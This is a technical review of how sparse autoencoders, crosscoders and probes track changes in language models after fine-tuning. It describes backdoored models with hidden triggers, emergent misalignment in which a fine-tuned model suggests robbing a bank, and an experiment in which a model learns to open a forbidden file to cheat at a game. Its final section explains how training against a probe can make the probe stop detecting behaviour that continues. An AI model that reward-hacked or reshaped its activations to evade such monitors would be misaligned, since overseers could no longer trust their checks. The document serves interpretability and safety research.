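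Galichin and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of six models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 100 on the base model's activations at each of three layers, about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the model. These SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations only moderately worse than the base models'. The researchers then ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept the tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of tokens kept across models was 13.0% in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers. Similar activations can't explain why the SAE transfers on these tokens.

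They computed two ratios on the selected tokens:

explained ratio = ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² / ‖x(chat) − x(base)‖²

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in at least one

An explained ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since exactly 100 latents are active on each token, these intersection ratios mean that the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them. The old SAE could therefore describe much of what had changed, using a different selection of latents.

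The thresholds for both ratios are easier to meet than they look. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, their squared distance is 20% of their squared length. Any SAE with a squared error below 20% of the squared length therefore has an explained ratio below 1, and at the other selected tokens the two activations are even further apart. With an explained ratio of 0.5, the error is still half as large as the change, so the change could include something that the old dictionary does not contain.

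The intersection ratio needs a baseline. Under the TopK rule, a tiny change in activations can swap the latent with the 100th largest value for the one with the 101st, which changes the set of active latents but hardly affects the reconstruction. Galichin and colleagues did not report the ratio on tokens whose activations stayed similar, so it is unclear how much turnover is normal.

Their result also does not refute the older explanation. Between 83% and 87% of tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and similar activations may well explain why the SAE works on those tokens. The shift in latents would then explain why it works on the rest.

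A frozen SAE also cannot distinguish an old concept being put to a new use from the same concept moving to a new direction. In the invented example where French moved to the "legal text" direction, the old SAE rebuilt the activation perfectly with a different latent, so both ratios would be 0, which is a perfect case of feature drift by these measures. But the model might just be storing French along a direction that used to mean legal text, without treating French sentences as legal text.

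Directions move in this way during pretraining. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also calls this movement "feature drift", and reports that directions kept changing after the features had acquired a recognisable meaning and settled only late in training. Fine-tuning may not move directions as much, but this finding is a reason to read the texts on which a latent fires in the later model before calling the latent repurposed.

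In one case study, Galichin and colleagues looked at particular latents to see how the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. They ranked latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. Only five of the top 64 appeared in both lists. Interventions confirmed that the chat model's top 64 latents together influence whether it refuses, and that the base model's top 64 have much less influence. This is the study's best evidence that old latents respond to new inputs after fine-tuning and that this change affects the model's behaviour.

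But the case study does not show that refusal consists entirely of old features. The best combination of the 64 chat latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, so it accounted for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The chat model was also given each request in its usual conversation format, while the base model was given it as plain text, which may explain some of the difference between the two lists. All the interventions took place in the chat model, so they don't show whether the same latents would have had the same effect in the base model.

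### Which latents change for which task

To find out which latents fine-tuning affects, Chopra subtracted each original activation from its fine-tuned counterpart and computed the main directions of these differences. In layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. In layer 22, the largest direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. Much of the change in layer 7 was therefore a similar shift across many tokens, while the change in layer 22 was more varied.

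Chopra then moved 500 original activations by one standard deviation along each direction and counted the latents that switched on or off. For each direction that switched an unusually large number of latents, Chopra looked up the published labels of the ten that switched most often. A language model sorted these labels into seven categories, including code, reasoning, safety and "collateral" (latents with no apparent connection to what an assistant does).

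Many of the selected latents had little to do with the task. In layer 22, 40% of those selected for the sentence task and 25% of those selected for mathematics concerned code, although neither task involves programming. In layer 7, half of the latents selected for mathematics were collateral. For training on refusals, the largest categories in layer 22 were reasoning (40%) and text structure (30%), and none of the latents concerned safety. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning is less targeted than the stable activations suggest.

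These percentages come from very few latents. The 40% for the sentence task is four out of ten. Chopra also did not report how common code latents are in the whole dictionary, so it isn't clear that four out of ten is unusual. The collateral share also varied with the choice of SAE. For tool calling in layer 22, it was 42.5% with the smallest SAE and 12% with the largest.

Chopra also claims that training on refusals, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers more than late ones, because it flipped 30 latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method always selects ten latents per unusual direction, so these counts reflect three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, not the total number of latents that changed. Chopra's cosines suggest the opposite, because refusal training changed the latents more in layer 22 than in layer 7, as every other task did.

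The switches occurred when Chopra artificially moved the original model's activations, so they show which latents are sensitive to the direction of the change. They do not show how often those latents fire in the fine-tuned model, or whether the model uses them differently. Chopra also did not steer or remove any latents.

### Features that persist, vanish or appear

A frozen SAE cannot gain or lose latents, so to count features that appear or vanish, researchers have to train a separate SAE on each model, even though random seeds also cause differences between SAEs. Horn and Elliott (2024) took this approach in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, using very small, one-layer language models. They trained a base model on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and another on simple children's stories. They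 then merged the two copies by choosing a point on an arc between their weights. The merged model was about equally good at Lua and stories. Its accuracy was 20% lower than each fine-tuned copy's in that copy's own subject, but about 20% higher than the base model's.

Each model had its own SAE with 16,384 latents. Horn and Elliott compared the latents' activity on 3 million tokens. They counted a latent in the earlier model as persisting if its activity had a correlation above 0.8 with that of a latent in the later model, and as having disappeared if not. They counted a latent in the later model as having emerged if it had no such match in the earlier model.

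Only 959 of the base model's latents, or about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model. The researchers could trace 1,210 of the merged model's latents to at least one of its two parents. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 first appeared during fine-tuning. Among the latents that survived from the base model through the Lua model to the merged model, 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked formatting such as indentation and line breaks. Most of these latents were related to code.

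A latent for assigning a value to a variable had close matches in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.85. It survived even fine-tuning on children's stories, which contain no code. Under the rule, a latent for Python's "except" clauses counts as having disappeared in the Lua model, where its closest match had a correlation of 0.41. But that match also fired on "except" and was seven times more active on other tokens, so the latent may instead have become less specific.

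The 6% figure probably underestimates how many features survived. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about a quarter of latents had no match when they changed only the SAE's seed, and a different SAE design or matching rule could raise that share. Horn and Elliott did not train two SAEs on any one of their models, and they trained each SAE on a different mixture of texts, so their counts combine changes in the model with changes in the dictionary. They also did not intervene on any latent, so a feature they count as persisting fires on the same tokens but may not have the same effect.

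### Predicting the changes before training

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use shifted latents to predict where fine-tuning will affect a model's performance. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions and compared its latents before and after with the same SAE. Of the 28,672 latents, the 100 that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most changed latents to zero quickly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while setting random ones to zero had little effect. However, this comparison favours the changed latents, because a random latent is inactive on most tokens, where setting it to zero removes nothing. Latents that were equally active but had not changed would have been a fairer control.

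Researchers can estimate which latents fine-tuning will change before they fine-tune the model. Zhang and colleagues placed two solved problems from the training set before a new question and measured which latents changed compared with the question alone. Of the 100 latents that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one on average. The overlap was 62 for fine-tuning on code and 57 for a dataset of health conversations.

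The SAE-based Transferability Score then measures how much these latents respond to another subject, such as law. The researchers take questions from that subject, once alone and once with solved examples in front, and compute

score = average over questions of Σ (hⱼ(with examples) − hⱼ(alone))²

where hⱼ is the activity of latent j and the sum runs over the 100 selected latents. A high score predicts a large change in the model's performance on that subject.

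Across three models fine-tuned on the mathematics problems, the score had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.81 with the actual size of the change. For Qwen, the similarity of the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which researchers can only measure afterwards, had a correlation of 0.61 with the size of the change. These results are less general than they sound because Zhang and colleagues selected the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle of a range usually makes a correlation stronger.

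The score predicts how much performance will change, but not whether it will rise or fall. This mattered little in these experiments because performance fell in almost every subject. Qwen's performance fell by 9.8% in engineering and by 0.2% in law, but its accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 81.3%.

The prediction worked poorly for reinforcement learning. The solved examples identified fewer of the latents that changed, and the score correlated only weakly with the change in performance. The correlation was strong again when the researchers used the latents that had actually changed, but they could identify these only after training, too late to predict its effect.

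Zhang and colleagues compute the score entirely on the earlier model, so only their explanation of the score depends on latents keeping their meaning. They describe the changed latents as mathematical, and 93 of the top 100 had that label, but they assigned the labels using the original model, with only mathematics, code and dialogue to choose from. They assume, citing earlier work, that a latent usually represents similar concepts after fine-tuning. The experiments measured how much each latent's activity changed, which would not show whether some of those latents had started to respond to something else.

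### Testing the effect on the output

Researchers have tested when features fire much more thoroughly than how features affect the output. The table below also includes *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, which examines a different kind of training but combines more of the tests.

| Study | How often or strongly latents fire | Which inputs they fire on | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
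| Galichin and colleagues | Overlap of active latents on the same tokens | Harmful and harmless requests, in one model pair | Interventions in the chat model only |
| Chopra | Latent cosine; switches after artificial changes | Existing labels, not checked again | Not tested |
| Horn and Elliott | Correlation of activity across models | Close reading of two examples | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Size of each latent's change | Broad subject labels from the earlier model | Setting latents to zero, without comparing the two models |
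| *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* | Average activity at 13 checkpoints | Tokens on which changed latents fire most strongly | Steering the earlier model; removing latents from the later one |

The reinforcement learning study tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it learned to solve mathematics problems. Only about ten latents in layer 27 changed substantially. Those that responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps became more active, while those that responded to the objects and units in the problem became less active.

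The researchers then took the latents that training had made more active and added their directions to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to a peak of 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Random directions did not produce the same peak. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers counted correct answers regardless of format. The latents therefore already affected the original model's output, mostly by changing how it presented its answers.

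A separate set of arithmetic latents behaved differently. Removing them from the trained model greatly reduced its accuracy on mathematics, while removing comparable sets of formatting or random latents made almost no difference. But adding the arithmetic latents to the original model produced only a small part of the improvement from training. Training may have changed how later layers use these latents. Alternatively, arithmetic may need them to be active at the right moments, in which case adding a constant amount to every token would not help in either model. The researchers favour the second explanation. Adding the same directions to both models, or removing them from both, would test whether the latents' effect had changed.

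## What an old sparse autoencoder misses in a newly trained model

A frozen SAE has a fixed list of directions. If further training gives the model a new concept with its own direction, the SAE has no latent for it. The new content then ends up in the reconstruction error, or it activates old latents whose labels describe something else.

### A new direction in an old dictionary

Suppose a model has three-dimensional activations, and its SAE has a "French" latent along (1, 0, 0) and a "computer code" latent along (0, 1, 0), both with a threshold of 1. Further training then teaches the model to detect when a user says something false. A false statement now produces an activation of length 2, and the old SAE's output depends on that activation's direction.

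| Direction of the new concept | Activation | Old latents that fire | Share of squared length left in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | None | 100% |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1.2, 0, 1.6) | "French" | 64% |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (1.6, 1.2, 0) | "French" and "computer code" | 0% |

If the new direction is (0, 0, 1), the large reconstruction error at least shows that something has changed. If it is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the reconstruction is perfect, and a researcher who trusts the labels will conclude that the model is processing French text about programming.

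Real SAEs have many more latents than dimensions, so their directions usually span the whole space, but only a few latents can be active at once, which limits how well they can rebuild a new direction. If an SAE for GPT-2 had 16,384 latents pointing in random directions, the one closest to a random new direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with it and could rebuild only about 2% of its squared length. Several dozen latents together could rebuild much more, but none of their labels would describe the new concept. Real latents and concepts are not random, so a new concept may well lie closer to an old latent than this.

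An SAE leaves some error even on the model it was trained on, so a large error doesn't prove that a newly trained model has learned a new concept. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines the part of this error that no linear function of the activation can predict. This part contains fewer features the SAE hasn't learned than the rest of the error does, but it accounts for a proportional share of the rise in the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation. Researchers therefore can't assume that a second SAE trained on the error would turn all of it into readable features.

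*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) gives direct evidence that an SAE's error can contain information about fine-tuning. It uses membership inference, working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, then trained a detector on each part. In Pythia models, using only the reconstruction weakened detection, and the error recovered much of the lost signal. The detector trained on the error did better than the one trained on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, across six architecture families. Text length, word choice and the length of the activation vectors did not explain the difference.

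The result shows that removing SAE latents to hide what a model was fine-tuned on may leave the evidence in place. We can't conclude from it that new skills or habits also end up in the SAE's reconstruction error, because no one would expect a dictionary to have a latent for something as unusual as having seen a particular document.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

To label new content, researchers need a dictionary trained on the later model too. Separate SAEs for the two models are hard to compare because they differ even when the models don't. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both. It is a tool for *model diffing*, the study of what changed between two models. Anthropic compares model diffing to software tools that show a programmer which 50 lines changed in a million-line program.

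A crosscoder for a base model and its chat version works as follows.

1. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations h(base) and h(chat) at the same layer.
2. An encoder reads both activations and computes a single activity for each latent j:

   fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ(base)·h(base) + eⱼ(chat)·h(chat) + bⱼ)

3. Each model has its own decoder, so every latent has two directions, dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(chat). The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation by multiplying that model's directions by the shared activities and adding them up, along with a fixed offset.
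4. Training reduces both reconstruction errors and, in the original design, a sparsity penalty:

   μ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

This penalty is a version of the L1 penalty used in ReLU SAEs. If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The lengths of the two directions, called decoder norms, should therefore show which model uses the latent. Minder and colleagues express the comparison as a number between 0 and 1:

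Δ = ½ × [(‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖) + 1]

Equal chat and base norms give Δ = 0.5, while a chat norm of 1 and a base norm of 0.05 give Δ = 0.975. A latent is *chat-only* if Δ is at least 0.9, *base-only* if it is at most 0.1, and *shared* if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why many "chat-only" latents were not new

A latent that only the chat model uses should have a base norm of zero, but Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can also produce a zero base norm for a concept that the base model represents.

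They call one of these *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.3, in the same direction, to the base model's. The penalty is 0.6 per unit of rebuilt length. Rebuilding the base model's contribution in full would add 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error. Rebuilding part of it is also worse than leaving it out. The base direction therefore shrinks to zero and the latent counts as chat-only, even though the concept is still present in the base model's reconstruction error. The penalty also shortens the rebuilt chat vector, but only from 1 to 0.7.

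The other problem is *latent decoupling*, where the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If the activity is 2 and each decoder norm is 1, a single shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty (before multiplying by μ). The separate latents add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4, and give the same reconstructions, so the training objective does not favour the shared latent.

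Minder and colleagues developed a test for both problems called *Latent Scaling*. It asks how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model after all. For each latent, they find the factor β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − y(x)‖²

where the sum runs over many texts and y is the base model's reconstruction error. They then do the same for the chat model, leaving the latent out of the reconstruction so that its whole contribution appears in the error. Dividing the base factor by the chat factor gives a ratio close to 0 if the concept is absent from the base model's error. In the shrinkage example, the factors are 0.3/0.7 and 1/0.7, so the ratio is 0.3. To detect decoupling, they repeat the calculation with the reconstructions in place of the errors. They accept a latent as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

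They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and does not penalise decoder norms. Shrinking a useful base direction therefore has no benefit, and representing a shared concept with two latents uses up two of the limited number of active latents. Both crosscoders were trained on activations from layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each has 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

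| Type of latent | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. The researchers also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the same number of BatchTopK latents, choosing those with the highest Δ. More of the BatchTopK latents were truly chat-specific, so stricter selection alone does not explain the difference. The researchers found the same pattern in two Llama models, and an L1 crosscoder that others had trained on Gemma had the same problems.

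These artifacts may also help explain why features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and respond to several unrelated things in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025). In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were also the hardest to interpret. But model-specific latents fired more often than shared ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder too, so the artifacts are probably not the whole explanation.

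### What the chat-specific latents reveal

The remaining chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One responds when the user states something false, and another when the user leaves out information the model needs. Others respond to questions about the model's own feelings or to requests for a summary. Several concern refusals but have different triggers. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, while another does the opposite.

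Adding the latent for harmful instructions to the chat model's activations for "How do I make cheese?" made the model first refuse, on the grounds that cheese-making is complex and requires safety precautions, and then give some general information. Adding the latent for stereotypes produced a warning about stereotypes and then an explanation of how to make cheese. In these examples, the latents affect the model's output in ways that match their labels.

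Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between the two models the latents account for. They added the chat-model contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then compared the output with the chat model's normal output using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two models partly share many of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. Near the start of a response, adding the half of these latents with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap between the models, while adding the other half closed only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, Δ did not identify the more important latents.

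When the researchers replaced the contributions of all latents in the base model with those from the chat model, they closed 78% of the gap between the two models near the start of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Replacing only the reconstruction error in the same way closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. Even a dictionary trained on the chat model therefore left much of that model's new behaviour unlabelled.

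Some of the 134 chat-only latents may also represent concepts that the base model already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now appears in different contexts. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with almost the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts. An SAE trained on the base model might already contain a latent for such a direction, but its label would describe the old context.

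BatchTopK may also miss some new concepts. It selects latents by their combined contribution to both models, so a shared latent that reduces each model's error by 0.6 takes priority over a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. When the researchers selected latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed the test did not increase.

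### Crosscoders across pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare checkpoints from a single training run. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to pretraining checkpoints of three language models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints where the models' grammar or activations changed sharply. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement tests rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion.

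Decoder norms do not show whether a latent matters for grammar, so the researchers estimated the effect of setting each latent to zero. They measured

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

before and after the change, separately for each checkpoint. A latent's Relative Indirect Effect is each checkpoint's share of the total effect, ignoring signs. If removing a latent changes m by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three checkpoints, the shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Here are some results for Pythia.

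| What the latent responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A researcher with only an SAE from the first checkpoint would have had little reason to study prepositions, since the preposition latent hardly affected the task until much later. The "woman" latent became less important and then recovered, so comparing only the first two checkpoints would have been misleading. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when the representations had settled. In OLMo, it mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

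These crosscoders used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. If the penalty shrinks a latent's direction to zero at an early checkpoint, removing the latent there will have no effect, and the latent will seem to emerge later. Shares close to zero therefore need a check such as Latent Scaling before they count as evidence that a concept was absent.

### Letting the old dictionary change

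In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic continued training the old SAE instead of training a new dictionary on both models. Each latent keeps its index during this training, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates.

They tested the method on models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. One model then repeats a hostile phrase, and another writes insecure code. An SAE trained further on such a model can change because the model is different or because it processes new kinds of text, so the researchers separated the two causes with two training paths:

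- **Data first.** They trained the SAE on the original model with some of the new texts mixed in, and then on the fine-tuned model with the same mixture.
- **Model first.** They trained the SAE on the fine-tuned model with the original texts, and then added the new texts.

They compared each latent's direction before and after the second step of each path. If a latent turned a lot in both, the new model had changed its direction even after it had adapted to the new texts, and the new texts had changed its direction even after it had adapted to the new model. For the hostile model, 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Anthropic's Claude then flagged latents whose most strongly activating texts seemed related to the trained behaviour.

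| Model | Flagged among latents that turned most | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile phrase | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, larger model | 8% | 4% |
| Control: ordinary model with the hostile phrase's texts | 17% | 3% |

The latents whose directions rotated most included one that fires when the model's written reasoning mentions the trigger. Adding this latent's direction made the model produce the hostile phrase with no trigger in the prompt. Setting the latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did. The old SAE had no latent with this direction and meaning, so someone who checked only the old SAE's labels would have missed it.

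In the control, the new texts alone produced an even higher flag rate, which is a reason for caution. Most of the latents flagged in the control responded to single words such as "HATE", their directions turned less, and adding those directions did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is good at finding relevant latents but also returns many false positives, which researchers have to rule out by steering. An early crosscoder also found relevant latents but did not separate them from unrelated ones. The stage-wise method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

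### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some changes are easy to find without a sparse autoencoder. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's. They averaged these differences separately at each of the first five token positions. The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

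The researchers interpreted an average difference vector in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt that makes the model output the word the vector most resembles, and they added multiples of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote answers. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and adding the vector turned the model's answers into recipes. For a model that had developed a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

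The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With the activation differences and five test prompts, it identified the general aim for 91% of the models. Without the differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 test prompts. For models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though that difference also included the effects of all the chat training.

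An old SAE might not reveal these traces. A small shift in activations shared by many unrelated texts may stay below the latents' thresholds and end up in the reconstruction error, where it has no label. Averaging over thousands of texts makes the shift visible because the differences specific to each text largely cancel out.

But these traces seem to be specific to narrow training, since the researchers found little or no trace after broad chat training. They think narrow training causes a kind of overfitting, in which the model constantly represents a subject that all its training examples share. When they replaced the component along the average difference with its value in the original model, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, improved on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated web text into the training data also weakened the traces. With equal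 amounts of both, the agent's average grade was never above 2 out of 5.

Researchers often test other methods on models with one narrow, deliberately planted behaviour. For example, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found that SAEs trained on activation differences isolated such a behaviour better than crosscoders did. Bricken and colleagues warn that narrow behaviours may have made their method look better. Success on these models does not show that a method would find one new behaviour among the many changes that ordinary chat training makes.

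### When the old dictionary was enough

OpenAI researchers used an old SAE to investigate a behaviour that appeared only after fine-tuning (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance, and the resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When asked for quick ways to make money, for example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

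The SAE predates this fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on advice. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activity on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 candidates. They steered the model with each candidate and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious answers.

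One of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, had an especially strong effect. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This is stronger evidence that the latent survived fine-tuning than firing patterns alone, because its direction affected the same behaviour before and after. The researchers could also use the latent to tell malicious models from harmless ones among those they tested, and in some cases its activity rose before sampled answers showed a problem.

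The old SAE probably worked because the fine-tuning used a concept that GPT-4o already had. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini by rewarding bad advice during reinforcement learning. A reward gives the model far less information than a set of example answers, so they suggest that training may use an existing representation of a malicious character. This fits Galichin and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often changes when existing features activate.

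*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar patterns in several other models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became more active, while features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. However, most of the 200 features at each end of the ranking concerned things like conversation structure or individual words, which have no obvious link to alignment.

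Wang and colleagues could pick out the relevant latents more easily because they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. They could test 1,000 candidates by checking whether each one produced malicious answers. Researchers who don't know what a model has learned have no such test. A ranking of old latents also can't include a concept that the old SAE lacks, so fine-tuning could have taught the model something new in addition to the toxic persona they found.

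## What happens to a probe when training penalises the concept it reads

When developers add a probe's score to the training objective, training can lower that score in two ways. The model may stop producing outputs that express the concept, or it may keep producing them with activations that get a lower score. Which happens depends largely on how the score enters the gradient, the calculation that determines how training changes each weight.

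### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose a model produces output y with probability p(y), and a probe assigns a penalty c(y) to the activations for that output. The expected penalty is

ω = Σ p(y) c(y)

A change in the weights can affect both factors, so the product rule gives

∇ω = Σ c(y) ∇p(y) + Σ p(y) ∇c(y)

The first sum is the *sampling term*, which changes how often the model produces each output. The second is the *activation term*, which changes the model's activations for a given output. Fel and colleagues derive a version for language models in which the probe scores every token and later tokens can count for less, but it has the same two terms.

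In a hypothetical example, a model answers a dangerous question harmfully 40% of the time, with a penalty of 0.9, and refuses the rest of the time, with a penalty of 0.1. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. If training reduces the share of harmful answers to 30%, the expected penalty falls to 0.34. If the share stays at 40% but the penalty for a harmful answer drops to 0.7, the expected penalty is also 0.34. Both outcomes score the same on the training objective, although in the second case the model is as harmful as before and the probe is worse at detecting it.

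Developers can use the score in three main ways:

- *Gradient through the probe.* They differentiate the score itself, which keeps both terms. If they train on a fixed set of texts instead of sampled outputs, only the activation term remains, because the model has no influence on which texts it sees.
- *Probe score as reward.* They treat the score as a plain number that makes an output more or less likely in future, which keeps only the sampling term. The activations still come from the model in training, so the score of a given text can change as a side effect.
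- *Score from a frozen copy.* They run each output through a copy of the model whose weights never change. The score of a given text is then constant, the activation term is zero, and only different text can lower the penalty. The drawback is that they have to run a second model throughout training.

The activation term can also improve behaviour, because later layers compute the output from the activations it changes. But the term itself doesn't favour changes that improve behaviour.

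### Five levels of monitoring

After training that penalises the concept a probe reads, "the probe no longer works" can mean several things. Fel and colleagues therefore test for the concept at five levels, each keeping less of the original probe than the one before.

| Level | What the researcher does with the later model |
|---|---|
| 1. Original probe | Applies the old probe unchanged |
| 2. Linear refit | Fits a new linear probe at the same layer |
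| 3. Nonlinear refit | Fits a more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, at the same layer |
| 4. Different layer | Reads the concept from another layer of the same model |
| 5. Different model | Gives the input or output to a separate model |

If the original probe fails but a linear refit works, the concept has moved to a new direction (re-encoding). If only the nonlinear refit works, the model stores the concept in a form that no linear probe can read. Success at level 5 shows that the text expresses the concept, but not that the trained model represents it.

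The distinction between the first two levels matters a lot because refitting a probe requires new labelled examples. Someone who has only the original probe sees low scores whether the concept has become rare or its representation has moved.

### Countdown and the forbidden file

Fel and colleagues compared all three uses of the score on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning. The prompt gave a range that included the target and told the model not to open a file containing the exact number. A correct answer earned 1 point on the first attempt and at least 0.8 on later ones, even if the model had opened the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also learn to earn full points without opening the file.

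Without a penalty, the share of games in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers estimated a direction for forbidden tool calls and subtracted each game's highest score along it from the reward. For the frozen version, they used a separate, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own direction. All three versions nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and the model eventually solved 96% to 98% of games honestly. Penalising a random direction did not help. Discarding the games in which the model cheated worked in only one of three runs.

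To test the original probe, the researchers ran the same set of games, played earlier by the untrained model, through each trained model, so any difference came from the weights. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden calls and its accuracy on permitted ones. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates with gradient through the probe, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the other versions. Refitted linear probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. These figures are averages over three seeds.

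After balanced accuracy dropped to 0.57, the original alarm was almost useless, but the probe may still have been able to rank examples. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the alarm threshold, so adjusting the threshold might have restored some of the accuracy without a new probe.

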